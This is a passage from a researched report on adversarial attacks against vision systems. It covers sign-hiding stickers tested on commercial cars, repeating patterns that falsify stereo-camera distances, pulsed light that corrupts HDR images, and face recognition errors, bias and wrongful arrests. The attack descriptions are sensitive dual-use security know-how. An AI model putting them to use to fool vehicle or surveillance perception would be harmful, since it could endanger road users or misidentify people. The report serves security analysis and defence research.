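A car, however, first has to find the sign in a wide scene, which requires a detector. Another paper from the sceptics, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), tested detectors on the altered signs. The team that had made the signs supplied the data and commented on the manuscript. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that the signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time.

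Two months later, three of the four original sceptics published an attack of their own. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) describes attacks that fooled YOLO and a second standard detector, Faster R-CNN, including some that used physical objects. By the end of 2017, both sides had been partly right. Altered objects could fool a detector from many viewpoints, but the changes had to be large, unlike the faint ones that had made adversarial examples famous.

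### Four cars on sale

Almost all of this work used networks that anyone can download. Carmakers keep their networks secret, and other software processes the output before the driver sees anything. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found only two earlier studies that had tried printed attacks of this kind on a commercial system, each on a single car model. They tested four models, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year and from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. To protect the makers, they listed five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they had tested.

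Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks and chose the three published methods that had worked across different networks in physical tests. One was a version of the stop-sign stickers that Eykholt's team had adapted to detectors in 2018. The others came from Zhao and colleagues (2019) and from Jia and colleagues (2022), who had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with the original researchers' advice. They designed each attack on two public detectors and hoped it would transfer to others.

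Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, with one car able to do both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attack methods and two public detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the team tested each one three times. They drove in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at no more than 5 miles per hour. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

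| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Ranking the attacks by their published rates also gave the wrong order, since the method with the highest published rate never worked.

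In all three runs, the two successful combinations hid the stop sign from the car that could recognise both kinds of sign, but that car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues do not know why. The maker may have tuned stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms, or the car may use an older network. The researchers reported the results to all four makers.

Three failed runs are too few to show that a car resists an attack, since even an attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in about one case in 20. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every sale by all five candidate brands, including the one they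 did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's models behave alike. If the untested car was the Toyota, the other four brands account for only about 19%.

### How a car remembers a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars store a sign once they have detected it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. The stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed its position, and a speed limit appeared as the car went by. Ordinary tracking software keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most, whereas these cars kept the sign until they reached its location, however long that took.

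This memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it, because one detection is enough to store it. To make a false sign appear, the attack has to work only once. If the car has m separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack works with probability f at chance number j, the probabilities of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

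If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five independent attempts, a hiding attack, which must work every time, succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so it succeeds 96.9% of the time. A laboratory that averages over images would report 50% for both.

Real chances are not fully independent, because a sticker that works in one second will probably work in the next, when the car has moved only a few metres. If all five chances always had the same result, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time, so the true figures lie between 50% and the figures for independent chances.

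Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the three hiding attacks. They measured how often each fooled public detectors at distances up to 30 metres, then estimated its success against a car with sign memory at ordinary road speeds. The table gives results for attacks designed on the target network (white-box) and for attacks transferred to six other networks.

| Hiding attack on stop signs | White-box, average over images | White-box, with sign memory | Transferred, average over images | Transferred, with sign memory |
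|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The stickers from Eykholt's team worked on every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away but on only 10.0% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. A car that missed the sign at first would therefore usually detect it before the junction. This is close to what Lu and colleagues predicted in 2017, although they expected the car to rely on a majority of correct detections, and here one is enough. The weak result at close range also explains why the attack scores better in the last column than with full knowledge of the network. The transferred version was weaker on average but did not fail so badly at any distance.

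Part of the fall from 51.6% to 6.67% therefore arises because researchers measured success per image in the older papers and per whole approach to a sign in the tests on cars. On the public networks, accounting for memory alone lowered the average success rate of transferred attacks from 39.1% to 12.6%.

Memory does not fully explain the results, however. The car without memory recognised the stop sign in every attacked run, and the only car that missed stop signs has memory. In each of the three runs where the attack succeeded, that car took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, although one second is enough to store a sign. If the attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would have succeeded in all three runs only about 1.4% of the time. The stickers must therefore have hidden the sign almost continuously.

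Driving slowly was sensible for safety, but it also made the failed hiding attacks on three of the four cars look weaker than they might be on a road. At 30 miles per hour, the same car would cover those 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. If an attack has a 50% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives it about a 21% chance of success at that speed, but less than 0.01% at 5 miles per hour.

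Sign memory protects against hiding attacks but makes appearing attacks more effective. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack was less successful than their hiding attack when measured image by image. Taking memory into account, Wang and colleagues estimated success rates of 64.2% for the transferred appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack. They did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure does not cover false signs. Sato and colleagues had reported a successful appearing attack on one Tesla model in 2024.

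Misleading written signs, which some newer models may obey as instructions, are a separate danger that has been studied mainly on drones and robots.

### False distances in stereo cameras

A car that misses a sign may still stop for the vehicle in front, provided that it judges the distance correctly. Many robots, drones and some cars do this with a stereo camera, which has two lenses a short distance apart. An object appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the shift is larger when the object is near. The distance Z follows from

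$$Z=\frac{fB}{s}$$

where B is the distance between the lenses, f is their focal length in pixels and s is the shift in pixels. The difficult part is matching each point in one image with the same point in the other. On a regular pattern such as a fence, one part looks much like the next, and the software can match the wrong ones.

If fB is 84 and a vehicle is 10 metres away, the true shift is 8.4 pixels. A wrong match that makes the shift 4 pixels too small makes the vehicle seem 19 metres away, while one that makes it 4 pixels too large makes the vehicle seem 6.8 metres away. A matching error of a given size therefore changes the estimated distance much more when it makes an object seem farther away than when it makes it seem closer.

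Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the apparent distance of a real obstacle. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. They tested:

- two widely used matching algorithms without neural networks, BM and SGBM
- three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
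- SGM-DDC, which combines stereo images with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light
- two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435.

With the ZED2, researchers could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. At 40 kilometres per hour, a car covers 12 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so an error of that size can leave a driver or a computer no time to react.

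The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) also describes a test of a driving system with a real vehicle. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of the vehicle, and the driving system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour. These were controlled tests of research software, and a carmaker's own system may combine its sensors differently.

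Existing defences did not stop the attack. The team's own defence uses the scores that stereo software gives for how similar two patches are. When a pattern repeats, several candidate matches get about equally good scores. This indicates that the distance may be wrong, and the software can then suppress it. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models so that they respond differently to such patterns. Many defences for digital images seemed effective until someone published an attack designed to get round them, and nobody has yet published one for this defence.

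In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues found that attacks that simply repeat a texture work well on digital images but poorly as printed patches, so they optimised the gaps in the pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports a patch tested on a vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. Even in poor light, the patch produced an error score above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks that adjusted individual pixels scored close to 0. *DoubleStar* created false obstacles in ZED and RealSense cameras using only light projected from two sources.

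Stereo vision can also fail without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects appear in ordinary scenes. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 200,000 images of flat pictures that look three-dimensional, and found that leading methods all misjudged their depth, whether they used one camera, two or more. The patterns in the Florida study also fooled older matching algorithms that contain no neural network, so replacing the network would not fix a fault that comes from the stereo method.

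Systems with a single camera have to learn distance from appearance, and digital attacks on them produce even larger errors. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the network in OpenPilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, by altering the region around the car ahead in recorded video. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. Beyond 20 metres, the average error was about 8 metres. One defence, randomly resizing and padding the image, cut the error at close range to 5 metres but produced errors of more than 20 metres for cars 60 to 80 metres away. The 34-metre error shows how badly the network can fail, but the attack edited pixels after the camera had recorded them, so a pattern on a real bumper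 may have a different effect.

### Pulsed light and combined exposures

An attack can also corrupt the image before any network receives it. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which takes short exposures for the bright parts of a scene and long ones for the dark parts in quick succession, then merges them. This works only if the light stays the same between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed light at cameras so that some exposures received more of it than others. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera, but no access to it or knowledge of its software.

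They tested eight cameras, including phones, security cameras and the comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same measured strength. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures instead.

The pulsed light lowered the median brightness of the Wyze picture by about a fifth, from 11.2 in the dark room with no attack to 9.0. Comparing it with the 68.2 measured under a steady light exaggerates the darkening, because the steady light itself brightened the picture. The camera's switch to low-visibility mode is better evidence that the timing of the pulses mattered. It happened in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the 20 trials with steady or randomly flashing light. The attack also affected a camera in the study that was not using HDR.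 More than a quarter of its frames lost at least half their brightness, though very few went almost black.

For the test with OpenPilot, the team parked a car and placed the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The screen normally shows a green path when the road is clear and a red one when an object is in the way. During the attack it showed neither. The part of the picture with a traffic cone lost more than half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter and were partly hidden by glare. Domeke and colleagues observed only the picture and the display, so they do not claim that the system failed to detect the objects or would have steered wrongly.

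Distance and daylight weaken the attack. In simulation the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and by day it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour would cross this 10-metre zone in 0.7 seconds. Stationary security cameras at night seem to be easier targets than cars.

The proposed defence compares the exposures before the camera merges them and discards one whose brightness does not fit the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the spoiled exposure every time without rejecting a good one, and it reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. However, the researchers spoiled only the longest exposure, and the filter would also have to handle ordinary flickering lights. Their prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second, though they did not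 try to make it fast.

### Knocking the sign over

In 2018, the stop-sign stickers were the standard illustration of why adversarial examples matter for security. Gilmer and colleagues gave three reasons why they thought it was a poor one.

They had looked for a real product or service where an attacker's changes must be invisible, and found none. Many attackers would like to be discreet, but they can use a more visible method if that fails. Even the famous stickers were "far from subtle". Their simpler alternative, knocking the sign over, works on every car, in any light and from any angle. Since signs go missing anyway, designers must already build cars that handle a junction safely without one. A sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs would not obviously be an improvement.

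The tests on commercial cars support much of this. Wang and colleagues used conspicuous stickers and consulted the inventors of the attacks, yet still failed in 28 of 30 combinations. Removing the stop sign would have worked against every car. Sign memory strengthens the argument, because a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, as removing the sign always does.

Invisible attacks do exist. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues used flickering LEDs to mark a sign with stripes that the camera records but people cannot see. This does not contradict Gilmer and colleagues, who argued that no attacker needs an invisible attack. But they conceded that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may last longer before someone stops it. A pattern projected for half a second has both advantages over a sign lying in the road, which any driver can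 report.

The argument about missing signs does not apply to false obstacles. A car can slow down as a precaution at a junction without a sign. If the software wrongly places the vehicle ahead 12 metres closer, the cautious response is to brake, which is what the attacker wants. Rampazzi warns that sudden hard braking endangers the vehicles behind. The objection that simpler methods exist still has some force, because an attacker could get a similar result by throwing a box into the road. But designers cannot dismiss the problem by saying that cars must cope with it anyway.

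In the paper, Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, who argued that errors of any kind make a system less secure, so a defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes matters worse. He replied that an attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks. In the tests on four cars, the two successful attacks were perfectly repeatable against one car's stop-sign detection but did not work on any other car. An attacker without that exact model to practise on could not have known in advance which pattern would work, or on which car.

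Gilmer and colleagues are therefore largely right about their example, hiding a stop sign. Their objection is weaker for attacks that make a system detect something that is not there, and it does not apply when stripes on a fence confuse a stereo camera without anyone intending harm.

### The same car in two kinds of test

Product tests can raise or lower an estimate of danger. The paper by Jia and colleagues reported an 89.8% transfer rate and a successful attack on a commercial car, so most cars could be expected to fail, but none of the four tested did. The stickers of Eykholt's team transferred only 18.9% of the time, yet they hid a stop sign from a popular car in every run. A low average across products can conceal a complete failure in one of them, and the other cars' good results do not protect that car's owner.

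These tests also come closest so far to directly comparing ordinary testing with a deliberate search on the same products, which the third premise requires. The cars made no mistakes in 15 runs with unaltered signs. The attacks caused six failures in 90 runs, all in one function of one car. On this small scale, the deliberate search found a fault that the ordinary test had missed. It also showed that the cars' sign memory, which the makers may have added for convenience, gives some protection against one attack and makes another easier.

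The search took Wang and colleagues only a little over two hours of driving for each car, plus the work of rebuilding the attacks. They also had to guess at the networks inside the cars, which a carmaker would not need to do.

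## Face recognition: official tests, police use and wrongful arrests

Police looking for a suspect may have only one blurred picture, whereas a car approaching a junction photographs the stop sign many times and may need only one correct reading. A wrong match by face recognition software can put an innocent person in jail. Government laboratories have measured the software's errors for years, so their results can be compared with what happened when police used it.

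### How software compares two faces

The software finds the face in a picture, moves it to a standard position and passes it to a vision network. The network turns it into an embedding, or list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce different ones. A common way to score the similarity of lists a and b is

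$$s=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies each number in a by the matching number in b and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers.

The system reports a match when the similarity score between two faces reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. Raising the threshold prevents some false matches but causes the system to miss more genuine ones.

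Similarity scores from different face recognition algorithms are not comparable. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm gives the pair a score of 0.41, which is a strong match because pictures of different people reach that score less than once in two million comparisons. A 2014 algorithm gives the pair 0.56, but with that algorithm pictures of different people reach the score about once in 500 comparisons, so it counts as a failure. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns against reading any similarity score as a probability, so an "85 percent match" reported by police does not mean there is an 85% chance that they have found the right person.

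### One claimed identity or a whole database

A phone or a passport gate checks one claimed identity by comparing the camera's picture with one stored picture. If it wrongly rejects the owner, the owner can try again. A search compares one picture with everyone in a database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If a single comparison goes wrong with probability f, the chance of at least one false match among N stored pictures is roughly

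$$1-(1-f)^{N}$$

Apple puts Face ID's false match rate at about one in a million. At that rate, a search of 180,000 pictures would produce a false match about 16% of the time, and a search of 19 million would produce 19 on average. These figures are only a guide, because some search algorithms do more than compare pictures one pair at a time, but they show why searching needs a much stricter threshold than unlocking a phone does.

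Detectives often search without a threshold. The software then returns the most similar faces in the database, perhaps 50 or 200 of them, for someone to examine. If the person in the picture is not in the database, the software still returns a list, and every face on it belongs to someone else.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to a match. Suppose that 100,000 people pass the camera and 10 of them are on the list. The system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which is about 100 people. Officers get about 109 alerts, of which 9 are right. In general, the share of correct alerts is

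$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}$$

where p is the share of passers-by who are on the list, h is the share of those people whom the system finds, and f is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Here it is about 8%, although the system is right about 99.9% of the people who pass.

Early trials in London had a similar problem. University of Essex researchers found that only eight of 42 matches were correct, as Thompson reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019).

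The College of Policing, which issues guidance to forces in England and Wales, suggests keeping false alerts below one per 1,000 faces in most operations. The false alert rate in the example above is exactly at that limit. At a rate of 1 in 57,000, there would be about two false alerts alongside the nine correct ones.

### What NIST has measured

The best software is now very good. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using pictures from other years. They found him even from a picture in full profile. He concludes that a search will succeed every time if several conditions hold:

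- the algorithm is a recent, leading one
- the person is in the database
- the stored picture is not too old
- nobody has manipulated the image
- the image has only limited quality problems.

He adds caveats for twins, covered faces, attacks and demographic differences. Very poor images, long-term ageing, injury and children's faces still cause errors.

Police control only some of these conditions. They can buy a recent algorithm, but they cannot improve a picture from a shop camera or know in advance whether the culprit is in the database.

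Image quality affects missed matches and false matches differently. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height for a tall person. False matches occur even between excellent photographs, mainly because some people look alike, but very poor images can cause them too. In Grother's tests, a face only 32 by 24 pixels received a high score against a picture of someone else, and turning the head away from the camera raised both error rates. Searching with a blurred picture is therefore risky, even if the operator expects it to produce no match.

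False match rates also differ between groups of people. Grother compared the rates of one identity verification algorithm for men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold for each group. The algorithm falsely matched pairs of eastern European men in about one in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs of west African men in about one in 1,550. NIST suggests that such gaps can arise when the training images include few people from a group.

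NIST also measures these gaps in searches, using 858,098 good-quality photographs from applications to search a database of about 350,000 people photographed at borders. In the examples it highlights, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A buyer can avoid most of the difference by choosing a better algorithm.

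The ratios depend partly on who is in the database. It holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, so each search for an East Asian woman has more chances to produce a false match. If most false matches are between women from the same region, the ratio per comparison for East Asian women is closer to 60 than 200. The database holds fewer west African women than eastern European women, so the search ratio for west African women understates the difference per comparison, which is about 50 times.

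The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replies that error rates can differ by a large ratio between groups and still be very small. In one of its examples, the false match rate was ten times as high for Black women as for white men, but still only 0.1%. This is a fair point about a phone or a passport gate, but in a search of 180,000 pictures, 0.1% per comparison would mean 180 false matches. An operator would therefore have to set a much higher threshold and accept more misses.

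### The UK's police search software

UK police can use face recognition software to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they make about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The pictures they search with come from security cameras, phones, doorbells and social media. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), published in December, reported the first public test of the software's accuracy and fairness for these searches.

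The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures it had left out. Without a threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches.

The searches for people who were not in the database gave very different results. The table shows how often the software found volunteers who were in the database. The last five columns show how often it returned someone else when the volunteer was not in the database.

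| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

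Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds another 7 people in every 100, but most of the additional false matches are of Black women and Asian people. The false match rate for white people at 0.80 is too small to measure precisely, which makes the ratio between the groups unreliable. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance.

The Home Office states that the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, and these are also the thresholds with large differences between groups.

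Who is falsely matched also depends on which groups police search for most. The laboratory recalculated the results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the searches had followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The share of white men among the top false matches rose from 4% to 29%, because police arrest so many of them. Black women still made up 9% of these matches but only about 1% of the arrests.

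The true error rates are probably worse than the table suggests. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well lit, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the real database is about 105 times as large as the test one. By the formula for searches, this larger size would raise a false match rate of 0.2% to about 19%, although the different mix of people in the real database would change that figure.

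The software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dates from 2020 and that several newer ones exist. The accuracy of the best algorithm on NIST's list therefore does not show how accurate a police force's software is.

In response to the test, the Home Office bought a new algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It also reissued guidance and asked for an inspection. This response is good evidence that deliberate testing can change what an organisation does. But the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before publication. The ICO called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

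### Why Essex Police stopped its cameras

Essex Police began regular live face recognition in August 2024, using software from the Israeli company Corsight. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that the force had taken a threshold of 0.6 from a test of a different company's algorithm. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so that test could not show whether the Essex system was fair.

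Essex Police commissioned two studies. For one, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. At the usual threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the system identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others, so a wanted Black person was more likely to be caught than a wanted white person passing the same camera.

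False alerts were rare, but four of the six people wrongly identified were Black, compared with a quarter of participants. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If each error had been equally likely to affect any participant, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time.

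Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 through an ICO audit, but the last deployment before it was on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

The other study gave better results. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory replayed video from five police operations in 2022, in which volunteers had walked past the cameras 3,988 times. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of those on the watchlist. With 18,000 people on the list, the laboratory expected one false alert per 5,700 passers-by. The hit rate ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a gap that could have been due to chance. The rate varied slightly more between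 locations and days, from 84% to 93%.

Nobody has established why one study found 89% and the other 51%. The laboratory's test was easier than police work in at least two ways. Its watchlist pictures were taken under controlled conditions on the day of each walk, while a real watchlist may contain a picture several years old. The volunteers had also been told not to look down at their phones.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found that the software disproportionately falsely identifies people. That is hard to reconcile with the results in Chelmsford, where four of the six errors involved Black people. The laboratory's result at a threshold of 55 doesn't settle the matter, because it is based on seven false alerts involving three people. At a threshold of 50, where there were 21 false alerts, the differences between groups were statistically significant,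 and Black women had the highest rate.

Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 on advice that a higher one would miss too many offenders and a lower one would add false alerts for little gain. Its own records, as reported in *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), show about 350 correct alerts and 4 false ones among 2,586,230 faces, or one false alert per 650,000 faces. They do not show how many wanted people the cameras missed. If the cameras missed half, as in Chelmsford, they would have missed about 350.

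The force told its ethics committee that poor pictures on the watchlist caused most of its false alerts, which fits NIST's warning about low-resolution images. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the supplier then made the system reject such pictures, which was a simple fix.

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's figures of 173 alerts and no false matches among 353,000 faces. That result is still compatible with a true false-match rate of about 1 in 118,000. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) tells every force to test routinely for bias in the software, the training data and the watchlist.

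### Patterned glasses, masks and injected video

The people in these tests were not trying to fool the software. An attacker may want to pass as someone else or to avoid a match with an existing picture.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition networks with patterns printed on spectacle frames. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the networks. One male wearer passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. In other attempts to pass as a chosen person, the success rate ranged from 16% to 100% of images. The results show that such attacks can work with real objects, but they do not predict success against a police search system, because the networks could recognise only 10 or 143 people.

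Simpler attacks, such as holding up a photograph or wearing a mask, require no knowledge of the network. Pictures of most people's faces are easy to find online. Many systems therefore include a detector meant to distinguish a live face from an imitation. In 2023 NIST tested 82 such programs from 45 developers on nine kinds of attack, including masks and photographs. Some programs caught two or three kinds well, but none caught them all. Newer products may do better, but a buyer would need results for each kind of attack to know.

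Attackers can bypass the camera by feeding recorded or artificial video straight into the software, so a detector that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen may find nothing wrong. Defending against this requires checking that the images come from a trusted camera. NIST's 2023 test of masks and photographs did not evaluate such checks.

In another attack on passport offices, an accomplice applies for a passport with a picture that blends two people's faces, and either person may then be able to use the passport. Grother reports that software examining the picture on its own works best on blends from programs covered in its training and does not generalise to new ones. Comparing the picture with a live photograph at the border works more generally.

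### Arrests of the wrong people

The known wrongful arrests happened without anyone attacking the face recognition systems. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 after bad face recognition results.

One of them was Jalil Richardson, whose picture came up as an "85 percent match" for a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied that nobody should assume face recognition was the deciding factor. The only other step Reason could identify was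 a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother.

A line-up that includes a suspect found by face recognition gives only partly independent confirmation of the match. When the software picks an innocent person, it does so because he resembles the culprit. Police then place his picture among pictures of people who resemble him. As the ACLU argues in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, a witness who remembers the culprit's face will tend to choose the man the software found.

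Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent at least four months in custody over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had matched her to a woman on surveillance video. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, a police officer appears to have relied on that match and on comparing the video with her social media and driving licence pictures, which again tested only whether she looked like the suspect. Her lawyer later obtained bank records showing she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. By then she had been unable to pay her bills, and she lost her house, her car and her dog.

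In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 based on a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective, who denies wrongdoing, is liable.

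### Whose mistake, and how often

In each of these cases the software returned the wrong person as a possible match, and investigators failed to make an ordinary check that would have cleared that person. Time cards and bank records were available in two of the cases. Better software might have prevented the false matches, but only better police work could have ensured that investigators checked them.

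Police and suppliers often reply that the software provides only leads, and this is usually the official policy. According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's department did not allow a match to be treated as proof of identity, and the Home Office requires trained staff to examine every result and look for other evidence. The arrests show that written rules do not guarantee these checks. McConvey, in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026), faults the police for treating candidate results as grounds for arrest. A match picked from millions of faces can look so convincing that an officer stops looking for reasons to doubt it.

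Suppliers also point out that the best algorithms are very accurate, which helps when the culprit is in the database. But if detectives run 1,000 searches without a threshold and the culprit is missing from the database in 300 of them, even a perfect algorithm will put an innocent person first 300 times. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also makes the closest innocent lookalike harder to tell apart from the culprit. A high threshold is a better safeguard. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the system made no false matches at a threshold of 0.90 and still found 92% of the people who were in the database, at least with good pictures.

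The 15 known wrongful arrests cannot give an error rate, because nobody has a full count of US police searches or of the arrests that followed them. Police do not always tell a suspect that software was involved, and the known cases tend to involve people who could prove they were somewhere else. Someone who lived near the crime, had no record of where they were that day and accepted a plea deal would probably not appear in the count. The true number is therefore likely to be higher than 15, but nobody knows whether it is 20 or 2,000. To calculate a rate, police would have to record every search, what the software returned and how each case ended.

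## Automated cars on public roads: crash investigations and fleet statistics

Companies that run automated cars on US roads have to report crashes to the government, and investigators have reconstructed a few crashes from the cars' own recordings. These records can show whether ordinary traffic triggers the failures predicted from benchmarks, and whether the rest of the car compensates for them.

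### Uber's crash in Tempe

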